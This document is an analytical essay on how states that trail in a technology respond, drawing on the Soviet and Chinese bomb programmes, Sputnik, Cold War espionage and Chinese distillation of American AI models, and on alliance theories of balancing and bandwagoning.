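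The Soviet programme still ran two years behind schedule. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. His experimental reactor started in December 1946, but the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium-producing reactor for a year, and they made no highly enriched uranium until 1951. They tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after the decree, and the speed alarmed Washington.

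Scholars estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Holloway agrees that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without spying, but more slowly. The estimate is necessarily rough, but the schedule makes it plausible. The spies delivered the design within weeks of the decree, and the Soviets spent almost all of the next four years finding uranium and learning to turn it into plutonium, work that the documents could shorten but not replace.

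### Sputnik and a rich trailing state

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Anybody with a suitable radio could pick up its signal, so the United States had unusually clear proof that the Soviets had reached orbit first. Most Americans who worried about Sputnik went further and concluded that the Soviet Union could also drop a nuclear warhead on the United States and was ahead in missiles generally.

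President Eisenhower had better evidence from U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union was still testing its long-range missiles and had not begun to prepare sites for them. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the Soviet lead at a few months at most. The Soviet warheads were still too large for the missile's nose cone, though Eisenhower did not yet know this. A US Army rocket could have launched a satellite a year earlier if the administration had not reserved the job for a separate civilian project.

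The pressure for a crash programme came from people who could not see the U-2 photographs. That November the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed to study fallout shelters, recommended raising the planned number of first intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years. Eisenhower told his advisers that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole list, whatever it did to the population. He thought such spending would damage the economy on which American security depended. He agreed to about $2 billion, roughly 5 percent of a defence budget of some $38 billion, and thought even that unnecessary. He could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

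Some measures that look like responses to Sputnik were already under way. US spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, the year of the launch. Before the launch, the Eisenhower administration had also been planning a satellite for 1958 and had decided to promote mathematics and science teaching. Sputnik gave the education bill momentum, and Eisenhower mainly wanted to stop Congress from going too far with it.

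The extra $2 billion, the new post of White House science adviser and a civilian space agency were much more clearly products of the crisis. NASA's history of its own founding shows how quickly a rich state can reorganise. NASA opened on 1 October 1958, three days short of a year after Sputnik's launch, with a budget of about $340 million. But 8,000 of its 8,240 staff came from an existing aviation research body. The United States had launched its first satellite on 31 January 1958, and by the end of 1960 it had launched 31.

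Eisenhower refused to turn this into a race to the Moon. He wanted no "all-out effort" on what he called glamour performances, and remarked that the country had no enemies on the Moon. The crash programme came under his successors. By 1966, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine, NASA was spending $5.9 billion, or 4.4 percent of the federal budget, primarily to land a crew on the Moon. That was about 17 times its first budget, before adjusting for inflation, and the United States had long since stopped lagging in satellites. The size of the programme therefore followed the political value of winning and the country's ability to pay much more closely than it followed the size of the gap.

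### China's bomb after the Soviet Union withdrew

In the late 1950s China met hardly any of the conditions for a sensible crash programme. It was poor, far behind the nuclear powers, and about to lose its only supplier of nuclear technology.

Mao Zedong authorised the weapons programme in January 1955, largely because of American nuclear threats, according to *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) dates the programme's official start to 15 January. In October 1957 Moscow promised China a prototype bomb and technical data. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to show that Soviet help always had limits. Soviet weapons scientists could lecture only on their own part of a 1951 design, and some Soviet teachers were so afraid of revealing secrets that they told their students only what was already in the newspapers.

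On 20 June 1959 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) wrote to Beijing that it would not hand over the sample bomb for now. It cited the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests and added that China would need at least two years to produce bomb material anyway. Shen and Xia trace the decision to China's shelling of an island off Taiwan in 1958, which had convinced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Mao was too reckless to have the bomb. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960.

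The withdrawal coincided with the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for rapid economic growth, which killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. In 1961 officials debated whether to continue with the bomb, and Mao ruled that they must, even if the Chinese "had to pawn their trousers". The CIA's *Cost of the Program* (2004), a declassified Cold War report, estimated that military spending might be near 10 percent of national income. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that Western experts later put the cost of the nuclear weapons programme at $4.1 billion, though any dollar figure for a closed economy is a rough guess.

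China tested a 22-kiloton bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet letter. It got there partly by concentrating on one bomb material. The Soviet Union had pursued every route to bomb material at once, but China halted work on its unfinished plutonium plant when the Soviet scientists left and relied on enriched uranium for its first bomb. It tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, in June 1967, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union almost four.

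Historians disagree about how much Soviet help mattered to China's nuclear programme. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites a study by the Chinese scholars Liu and Liu, which found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. It concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid. Shen and Xia call the withdrawal a serious setback that came "far too late" to stop the programme, because Soviet engineers had already helped China establish a whole nuclear industry. The second reading seems better, because China's ability to carry on alone after five years of training and equipment does not show that it could have started alone. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* adds that Chinese planners had built a parallel programme in case the aid stopped.

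A secretary at the Soviet embassy later called the cut-off a blunder, because it came too late to stop the bomb and lost Moscow its influence. Shen and Xia think it may even have hardened Mao's resolve. But China had decided to build the bomb more than four years earlier, so the cut-off changed the programme's pace, route and name (it became Project 596, after the year and month of the letter) but not its purpose.

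American export controls on chips partly resemble the Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid to China. Each time, a supplier cut off a customer that had already learned a good deal, and the customer turned to building its own. But China needed only a working bomb in 1964, whereas a working Chinese chip is of limited use if it costs far more to run than the one Nvidia will be selling next year.

### China's AI effort

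Beijing says it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state support at every stage from chips to applications. A state fund of $8.2 billion invests in AI start-ups, and a National Integrated Computing Network pools the computing power of public and private data centres. Cities run state-backed laboratories and give firms vouchers for subsidised computing. By 2030 the government wants an AI industry worth $100 billion that adds more than $1 trillion to the rest of the economy. Most of the money for models still comes from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which invest tens of billions of dollars.

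The state plays its largest role in chips. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. The government backs domestic alternatives to Nvidia's chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series, and to the American software that most AI developers use.

China also needs its own machines for making the chips. The most advanced ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. It cannot export them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype that generated the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. This project is the part of China's AI effort most like the Soviet bomb project, in its secrecy,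 its official deadline and its reliance on another country's design.

In mid-2025, RAND found that results lagged well behind the spending. Developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment had set back mass production of Chinese AI chips by years, and Chinese software was too immature to replace American software. Officials wasted some of the state's money by allocating chips badly. Firms also had to choose between using scarce chips to improve their next model and accepting slower progress while they learned to work without American technology. The wide gap in computing power suggests that these limits remain, though smuggling chips and renting them abroad relieve them somewhat.

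Much of this effort predates any recent proof that China was behind. The 2030 target dates from 2017, before the American controls on AI chips, and the chip fund is older still. The turn to self-reliance is easier to link to the gap. RAND says that tensions with the United States reshaped a broader industrial policy around self-reliance, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. That was only three months after the stir over DeepSeek's R1, when Chinese models looked strong. The turn was a response to being cut off from chips and had little to do with a seven-month deficit in test scores.

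Work on self-improving AI has also begun, mostly in companies. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If it works, the first country to achieve it might gain a permanent lead. That would make T very short for a trailing state, so a four-year programme would be pointless but a one-year programme would be urgent.

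Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Chinese companies and researchers were only beginning to raise the subject. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told a room full of policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and that she could already see a practical path to it. Officials have therefore heard the idea, but a developer's forecast to an audience that included investors is weak evidence of a state programme.

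### What hurry costs in safety

The Soviet project shows how a crash programme can remove the people who would normally object. The decree of August 1945 barred outsiders from interfering or asking questions, so no independent inspector could stop work at a plant. Beria kept a representative at each nuclear plant who acted as a deputy director. A story circulated among the scientists that Beria had a list of who would be shot or imprisoned if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. An engineer who believed it might hesitate to report a fault that meant months of delay.

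From 1949 the plutonium plant in the Urals released radioactive waste into the Techa river, where people in the villages downstream got their water.

The American example is milder. After Sputnik, Eisenhower promised a satellite for December 1957, and the first full test of the new Vanguard rocket became the country's answer to the Soviet Union, with the world's press watching. On 6 December the rocket rose about a yard and exploded. Nobody was hurt, and the main damage was to American prestige, whereas in a less hurried programme the explosion would have been an ordinary test failure.

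There are some reasons to suspect that Chinese AI developers have cut back on safety to catch up. ChinaTalk has described how hastily Chinese laboratories release their models, which leaves less time for testing. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

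These findings show that safeguards are weaker, but not that the wish to catch up is the cause. DeepSeek had less money and fewer staff than its American rivals, and it releases its weights, so users can strip out many safeguards anyway. A developer in that position might neglect safeguards even if it were level with its rivals. Better evidence would be a developer that shortened its testing after it learned that a rival was ahead, or officials who told it to. Neither finding comes close to that. The race models predict that a hostile trailing state will take fewer precautions, and China's record so far is consistent with that prediction but does little to confirm it.

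### Heavy funding without a single dash

China's spending can be read as evidence that it has no crash programme for AGI. RAND observes that while Washington sometimes talks of a race to AGI, the discussion in Beijing is less abstract and centres on economic and industrial uses. The spending is consistent with this, as it goes to robots, health care, drones, driverless cars and dozens of local pilot zones. A government that wanted one superhuman model as fast as possible would be unlikely to spread its funds so widely, and Stalin's programme had a single committee, product and deadline.

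China could hide a crash programme, as the Soviet Union did, but secrecy would be harder because an AGI project would need an enormous number of chips. China is short of chips, and officials would have to take them from companies that already complain of shortages. A project that needs only a laboratory and some engineers can stay out of the news for years, as the Shenzhen prototype did.

The pattern looks fairly rational under the formula. Chinese companies already keep within about half a year of the frontier, partly by distilling American models, so the state would gain little by taking over. Even if it reached the frontier, it could fall behind again within months. Beijing has instead concentrated its money and secrecy on chips, where the gap is much larger and private firms cannot close it alone. The ability to make advanced chips would also stay useful for decades whether or not anyone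 builds AGI. The calculation would change if China's leaders came to believe that AGI was near and that second place was worthless, or if an American system did something as unmistakable as Hiroshima. The first visible sign of a crash programme would probably be an order transferring chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and their rivals to a single laboratory.

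## How much of the gap can espionage and copying close?

While China works on making its own advanced chips, its developers can stay close to the leader by taking what the leader has already made. A trailing state can take the ideas behind a model, its weights, or the chips that run it, or it can copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Each method closes part of the gap for a while but leaves the state without something else it needs.

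### Ideas, weights and chips

Ideas are the hardest to guard, because they travel through published papers, gossip and engineers who change jobs. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI gives two examples of how fast they spread. Several developers built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

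Epoch AI notes that even a copier who understood a new model perfectly on release day would still need a training run of perhaps three months. If American companies also keep their best models in-house for two months, as ChinaTalk guesses, that copier would trail by about five months. *The Imitation Trap*, in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, describes a similar lag, with Chinese equivalents of new American models appearing roughly four to six months later.

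Copiers also still have to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before selling shares, used less than half of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for signs that followers can skip experiments, and found one in MiniMax's figures but none in Z.ai's.

The strongest public case of stolen ideas is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while preparing to launch a start-up in China. The verdict does not show that Beijing sent him or that the files improved any Chinese system.

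Stolen weights would give a state much more. It could run the leader's model in secret, remove its safeguards, and train its own models on as many answers as it liked. But it would not get the training data, or the people and computing power that will produce the successor, so the benefit would be temporary. A state seven months behind that stole the leader's best model today would gain roughly seven months, because its own developers would have reached that level by then anyway. The gain would be larger if the stolen model sped up the state's own research.

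A state with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model. A hacking unit might need only a few hundred copies, but the shortage would hurt a government that wanted the model in every factory or thousands of copies doing AI research.

The American accusations against Chinese developers are about copying models' answers rather than stealing their weights, but specialists also worry about theft of weights. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry and government, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. The ranking reflects their concern and is not evidence that theft has occurred. Some of the researchers disclose that they also work for a company that sells security testing to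 AI developers.

Smuggled chips ease the shortage of computing power that limits a trailing state's other efforts to catch up. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is only about 5,000 chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden and prosecutions reveal only part of it.

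A smuggled chip works as well as a legal one, but owning it does not give the buyer the ability to make more, and the supply can stop. Renting chips abroad has the same weakness. According to Ahmed, Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases after Washington tightened its rules on data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Moonshot also faces a publicly unproven allegation that it used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

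### What distillation transfers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the copier can use the same service as any customer. It helps most where the leader has used the most computing. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives its model problems and rewards the successful attempts, which takes a great deal of computing. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts such techniques at more than half of American firms' computing, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A copier that can collect the successful solutions avoids much of the computing needed to find them.

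Small models gain a lot from training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek raised one of its small models from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test by training it on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that training a small open model from Meta on worked solutions by three American models raised its score on school-level word problems from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on the questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 percent, so most of the gain came from the worked steps.

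On competition mathematics, the worked solutions brought the same model to between 12 and 16 percent, while final answers alone brought it to 11 percent. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it compared copies of DeepSeek's R1. Small copies keep narrow skills much better than broad knowledge. A copy with 1.5 billion weights scored 84 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97, but only 34 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5.

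Distilled models are also weak on long tasks. A model that has only imitated good solutions has seldom seen its teacher recover from a mistake, and its own mistakes pile up as a task goes on. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point and adds that distillation can bring a model close on benchmarks without this ability to recover. If so, published benchmark gaps may understate how far a distilled model trails in actual work.

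### What the Americans allege and what they have shown

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers. The daily averages below assume that the longer campaigns ran for the full three months.

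| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic says it identified the developers from network addresses, account details that matched senior staff, and in some cases what other companies saw on their own systems. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Still, the claims are specific enough that a developer could rebut them in detail if they were false.

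On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

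The advisory is weaker evidence than its three signatures suggest. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that it "provided no evidence", and the advisory does state its accusations against each company without support. At least one accusation cannot be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

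The accusation about Kimi K3 is also shaky. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the agencies repeated the claim in September. Braden Hancock, an AI researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable had been public only since 1 July, leaving about two weeks to collect the data, train the model and release it. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian account of the dispute, adds that Kratsios offered no concrete evidence. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. Hancock's objection doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older Claude models, which most of Anthropic's evidence concerns.

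Beijing defended distillation more than it denied the facts. The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's fuller statement, in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, also accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models.

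Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that American companies increasingly distil Chinese models for their own needs. But the makers of those models chose to release the weights, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China at all. Some Chinese researchers still see nothing wrong with distilling American models, because American companies trained them on text taken from the internet without paying.

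Chinese sources offer better evidence of how common distillation is. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they show researchers using American models to produce training data, companies building software to automate the work, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though Anthropic says many of the accounts used fake identities and stolen cards.

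It is well established that Chinese developers and researchers train on the outputs of American models, and that the Chinese government approves of the technique. The volumes Anthropic reports are plausible but rest on the company's own account. Nobody has shown that the government directed any of the campaigns.

### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's gap, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues instead that answers from American models give a helpful start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing them would not slow it much.

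Epoch AI's estimate falls between these. It guesses that distillation can save a developer several times the compute, but not ten times. A fourfold saving would cut a 16-fold compute disadvantage to fourfold, which is still a large gap. Epoch AI says its evidence is patchy and mixes savings in data with savings in model size. Chan told Congress that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, citing the original research that Chinese developers publish and their large presence at leading conferences.

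The history of the gap fits a middle view. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers the period since 2023, but the alleged distillation campaigns began only in late 2024. If distillation were the core of Chinese development, the gap should have clearly narrowed after that, unless distillation was offsetting a growing disadvantage in chips. That is plausible, because the difference in training compute did grow over the period.

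ByteDance is a rough comparison. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models, and he acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. This is only one remark about one company, but he had little reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision.

A better test began in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99 percent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Whether that is enough to stop copying depends on how much data a copier needs. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A tenfold cut would leave 10 billion, still more than the R1 distillation needed, while a hundredfold cut would leave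 1 billion, which is less. Copying frontier skills probably takes more data than copying R1's did.

If China falls further behind over the following year, that would suggest distillation mattered a good deal. But Washington tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate the effect of those rules from the effect of the limits on distillation.

### What earlier copiers gained

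The Soviet Union ran a huge programme of technology theft during the Cold War. The West learned its scale largely from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology and passed nearly 4,000 documents to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982 under the code name Farewell. The documents described a system in which ministries requested particular Western technologies and the intelligence services tried to obtain them. According to a 1985 US government report, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology.

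The thefts saved Soviet engineers time and money, but Soviet computing stayed behind. AI Under Heaven retells a story from the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War*, in which a Soviet bureaucrat hands engineers a smuggled Texas-made microchip and orders them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that the policy of copying condemned the country to second place. The Soviet economy had many other faults, so copying was not the only cause.

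The Farewell documents also showed the Americans what the Soviets wanted to steal. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the case, later wrote that the United States responded by letting flawed chips and designs reach Soviet buyers. In 2026 the American agencies similarly advised AI companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Both tactics exploit the copier's need to trust what it copies.

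Copying can also leak secrets to the company being copied. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Anthropic says these requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

The best measurement of how much industrial espionage helps a country catch up comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the surviving database of the East German foreign intelligence service, which logged about 190,000 pieces of information from informants between 1970 and 1989. It matches these records to 16 industrial sectors and tests whether the sectors that received more stolen information then closed more of their productivity gap with West Germany.

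Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the average productivity gap between East and West German industry would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. Even so, East German industry was still far less productive than West Germany's when the state collapsed. A small number of valuable reports produced most of the benefit, which was greatest in the sectors already closest to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that espionage displaced East Germany's own research.

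These results suggest that theft could work well in AI, since Chinese developers are only months behind and know how to use what they take. The comparison is loose, though, because Glitz and Meyersson measured whole industries over two decades, in an economy where prices and targets were political, and AI models go out of date much faster than chemical plants.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become too complex to copy from a stolen blueprint alone. A copier also needs specialised factories, experienced engineers and knowledge that exists only in an organisation's habits. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years. China had far more access to information about American stealth fighters than Germany had had about those battleships, partly through hacking,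 but still struggled to match the fighters, especially their engines.

Finished AI models are an exception to this argument, because a copied file of weights works exactly like the original. The argument still applies to whatever produces the next model, and most strongly to chips. Data pipelines, judgement about which experiments to run, and the skill of keeping thousands of chips working together are hard to steal in one go.

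### Whether proof of inferiority leads to more theft

States seem to steal whether or not they have proof that they are behind. The Soviet Union and East Germany routinely collected foreign technology for decades, and Soviet atomic spying began years before Stalin felt any urgency about the bomb. If the American agencies are right, DeepSeek was distilling American models by late 2024, before CAISI had published any evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Companies near the frontier copy as well. Elon Musk has said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok.

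Learning that a better model exists changes which model a laboratory copies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The number of exchanges that Anthropic reported rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September. Better detection, stronger models or a worse shortage of chips could all explain the rise, and the figures are not evidence of a decision in Beijing. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude because they lacked chips and good data, and "Just to be fast".

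Copying probably calms a trailing state in the short run. If its companies can cheaply stay half a year behind, its government has less reason to begin a crash programme or threaten the leader. But this calm depends on access that the leader can withdraw, and copying may displace research that could put the state ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Zhang told his staff that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake anyone. Both men have an interest in promoting original work because their companies would gain from it, but their point is consistent with the East German evidence.

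Copying answers also works only on models the leader sells. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. If American companies keep more of their best systems to themselves, distillers will fall further behind the real frontier, and stealing weights will become more tempting.

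## When does a trailing state accept its position or side with the leader?

A trailing state that relies on copying the leader can put off deciding whether second place is tolerable, but it may have to decide if the leader cuts off its access. Acceptance can mean siding with the leader, as Britain did when it bought American missiles. It can mean dropping out of the contest while staying independent, as Sweden did when it gave up its plans for a nuclear bomb. It can also mean conceding the field where the leader is strongest and competing in another. These policies can look alike for years because none of them requires a crash programme, but states adopt them for different reasons and they fail in different ways.

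### Why states usually resist

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) is the standard account of why states resist a dangerous power (balancing) more often than they join it (bandwagoning). Walt found that balancing was far more common, but that states balance against threats, not against power alone. How threatening a state seems depends on its total power, its proximity, its ability to attack, and how aggressive its intentions look.

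Perceived threat explains why so many countries sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). Western Europe joined Washington instead of opposing the strongest power because the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a trailing state's response to AI inferiority should depend less on the test scores of the leader's models than on what the trailing state expects the leader to do with them. Britain is further behind the United States than China is, but it has much less reason to fear American AI.

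Even weak states often resist. In 1946 Soviet-backed rebels held the Iranian province of Azerbaijan, and Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation by signing an oil agreement with Moscow and bringing three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. By late September he had decided conciliation was failing, and in October he removed the communists. Washington did not promise to sell Iran arms until after he had done so. Walt's notes suggest that Iran resisted because of the Soviet threat and that American promises had little to do with it.

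Walt expects some states to give in, most likely those that are too weak to affect the outcome, have no credible ally, or join a war when one side has nearly won. The last case matters most for AI. A government that thinks its rival is a few months ahead can still hope to catch up, but one that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon is more like a small state in the last weeks of a war, which may still have time to get good terms.

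### Siding with the leader for gain

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt was bound to miss states that join the stronger side because they want something, since Walt defined bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and studied only threatened states. Schweller argued that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains. Because balancing requires sacrifices that bandwagoning usually doesn't, he expected bandwagoning to be more common than Walt claimed.

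Among Schweller's cases, Russia in 1807 comes closest to confirmed inferiority. Napoleon had just destroyed its army at Friedland, making its weakness clear. He then offered Tsar Alexander I a new frontier on the Vistula and control of Finland. Alexander accepted, joined the trade war against Britain, and stayed loyal when France fought Austria two years later. Prussia had suffered a similar defeat at Jena, but Napoleon took a third of its territory and left French garrisons in the rest. In 1813 both countries fought in the coalition that defeated him. Schweller thinks that coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies, including Russia.

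Schweller concluded that states choose sides mainly according to whether their political goals are compatible. States content with the existing order join the side that defends it, even when that side is stronger, while discontented states are drawn to a rising challenger. This helps explain why Japan or Britain would build on American AI. By the same logic, China is unlikely to follow the United States, however large the gap, because it objects to much of the US-led order.

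Schweller's examples show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but he chose them to make that point, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The rulers in his examples gained land, which they could hold with their own troops. Access to a model on an American server is a much weaker reward, since the company or its government can end it overnight.

### Looking for status elsewhere

A state can also care about its rank, apart from security or profit. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) uses social identity theory, a psychological theory that groups want a distinctive and positive identity. According to an Air University Press review of Larson and Shevchenko's later book, a state unhappy with its rank has three strategies. It can imitate higher-ranked states in the hope of joining their club (social mobility), try to equal or beat them (social competition), or present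 a supposed weakness as a strength (social creativity).

*Prestige Matters*, a policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko from the same year, traces China and Russia through these strategies after the Cold War. Both were still shut out of prestigious Western institutions after making domestic reforms, so they tried to compete. China's missile tests near Taiwan frightened its neighbours, and Russia found no partners for a front against the United States. Once both governments saw that American primacy was secure, they looked for prestige in ways that did not challenge it. China joined regional organisations, proposed a free trade area with Southeast Asia, and sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

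Russia offered itself as an equal partner in the war on terror after September 2001. It shared intelligence, tolerated American bases in Central Asia and gave up a large listening post in Cuba. Washington then invaded Iraq without consulting Moscow and backed popular uprisings in Russia's neighbours, and by August 2008 Russian troops were in Georgia. Russia had accepted its position because it expected to be respected as an equal, and it stopped accepting it when Washington did not treat it as one.

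Russia's trajectory may also have mattered. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that a status-seeking state's willingness to take risks depends on whether its power is rising or falling, and uses this to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. A rising state can be patient because its rank will probably improve anyway. If that is right, a Chinese government that thinks the AI gap is closing should be less confrontational than one that thinks it is widening, even if the gap is the same size.

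### Britain, France and Polaris

Britain and France both trailed the United States in missiles in the early 1960s and chose opposite policies. Their case differs considerably from the main one because they trailed an ally, but it holds the leader and the technology constant.

Britain had learned early that it could not count on American help. Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, so Britain built its own atomic bomb, which it tested in 1952, and then a hydrogen bomb. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958. But in 1960 Britain cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. Two years later the Americans cancelled Skybolt for their own reasons, leaving Britain without the weapon it had planned to use as its future deterrent.

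Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President Kennedy in Nassau in December 1962 and persuaded him to sell Britain Polaris, a missile fired from submarines. Britain paid the price of the missiles plus 5 percent towards the research. It supplied its own submarines and warheads and assigned the force to NATO, except when its supreme national interests were at stake. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, and British submarines still carry American missiles.

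Kennedy offered President de Gaulle Polaris missiles on similar terms, and de Gaulle turned him down in January 1963. France had no submarine to carry the missiles and no warhead that fitted them, so the offer was worth less to France than to Britain. De Gaulle also thought that no country could leave its survival to another. France put its first nuclear bombers into service in 1964 but had no missile submarine on patrol until 1972. It paid far more for its nuclear force than Britain did, and in the 1970s the United States quietly began to help it anyway.

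Britain and France both knew they were behind, and both were under American protection, so knowledge of the gap can't explain why they chose differently. Their experience with the United States probably explains more. In 1956, American pressure forced both to abandon their invasion of Egypt. Britain then worked to repair its relations with the United States, while France concluded that it needed weapons the United States could not withhold.

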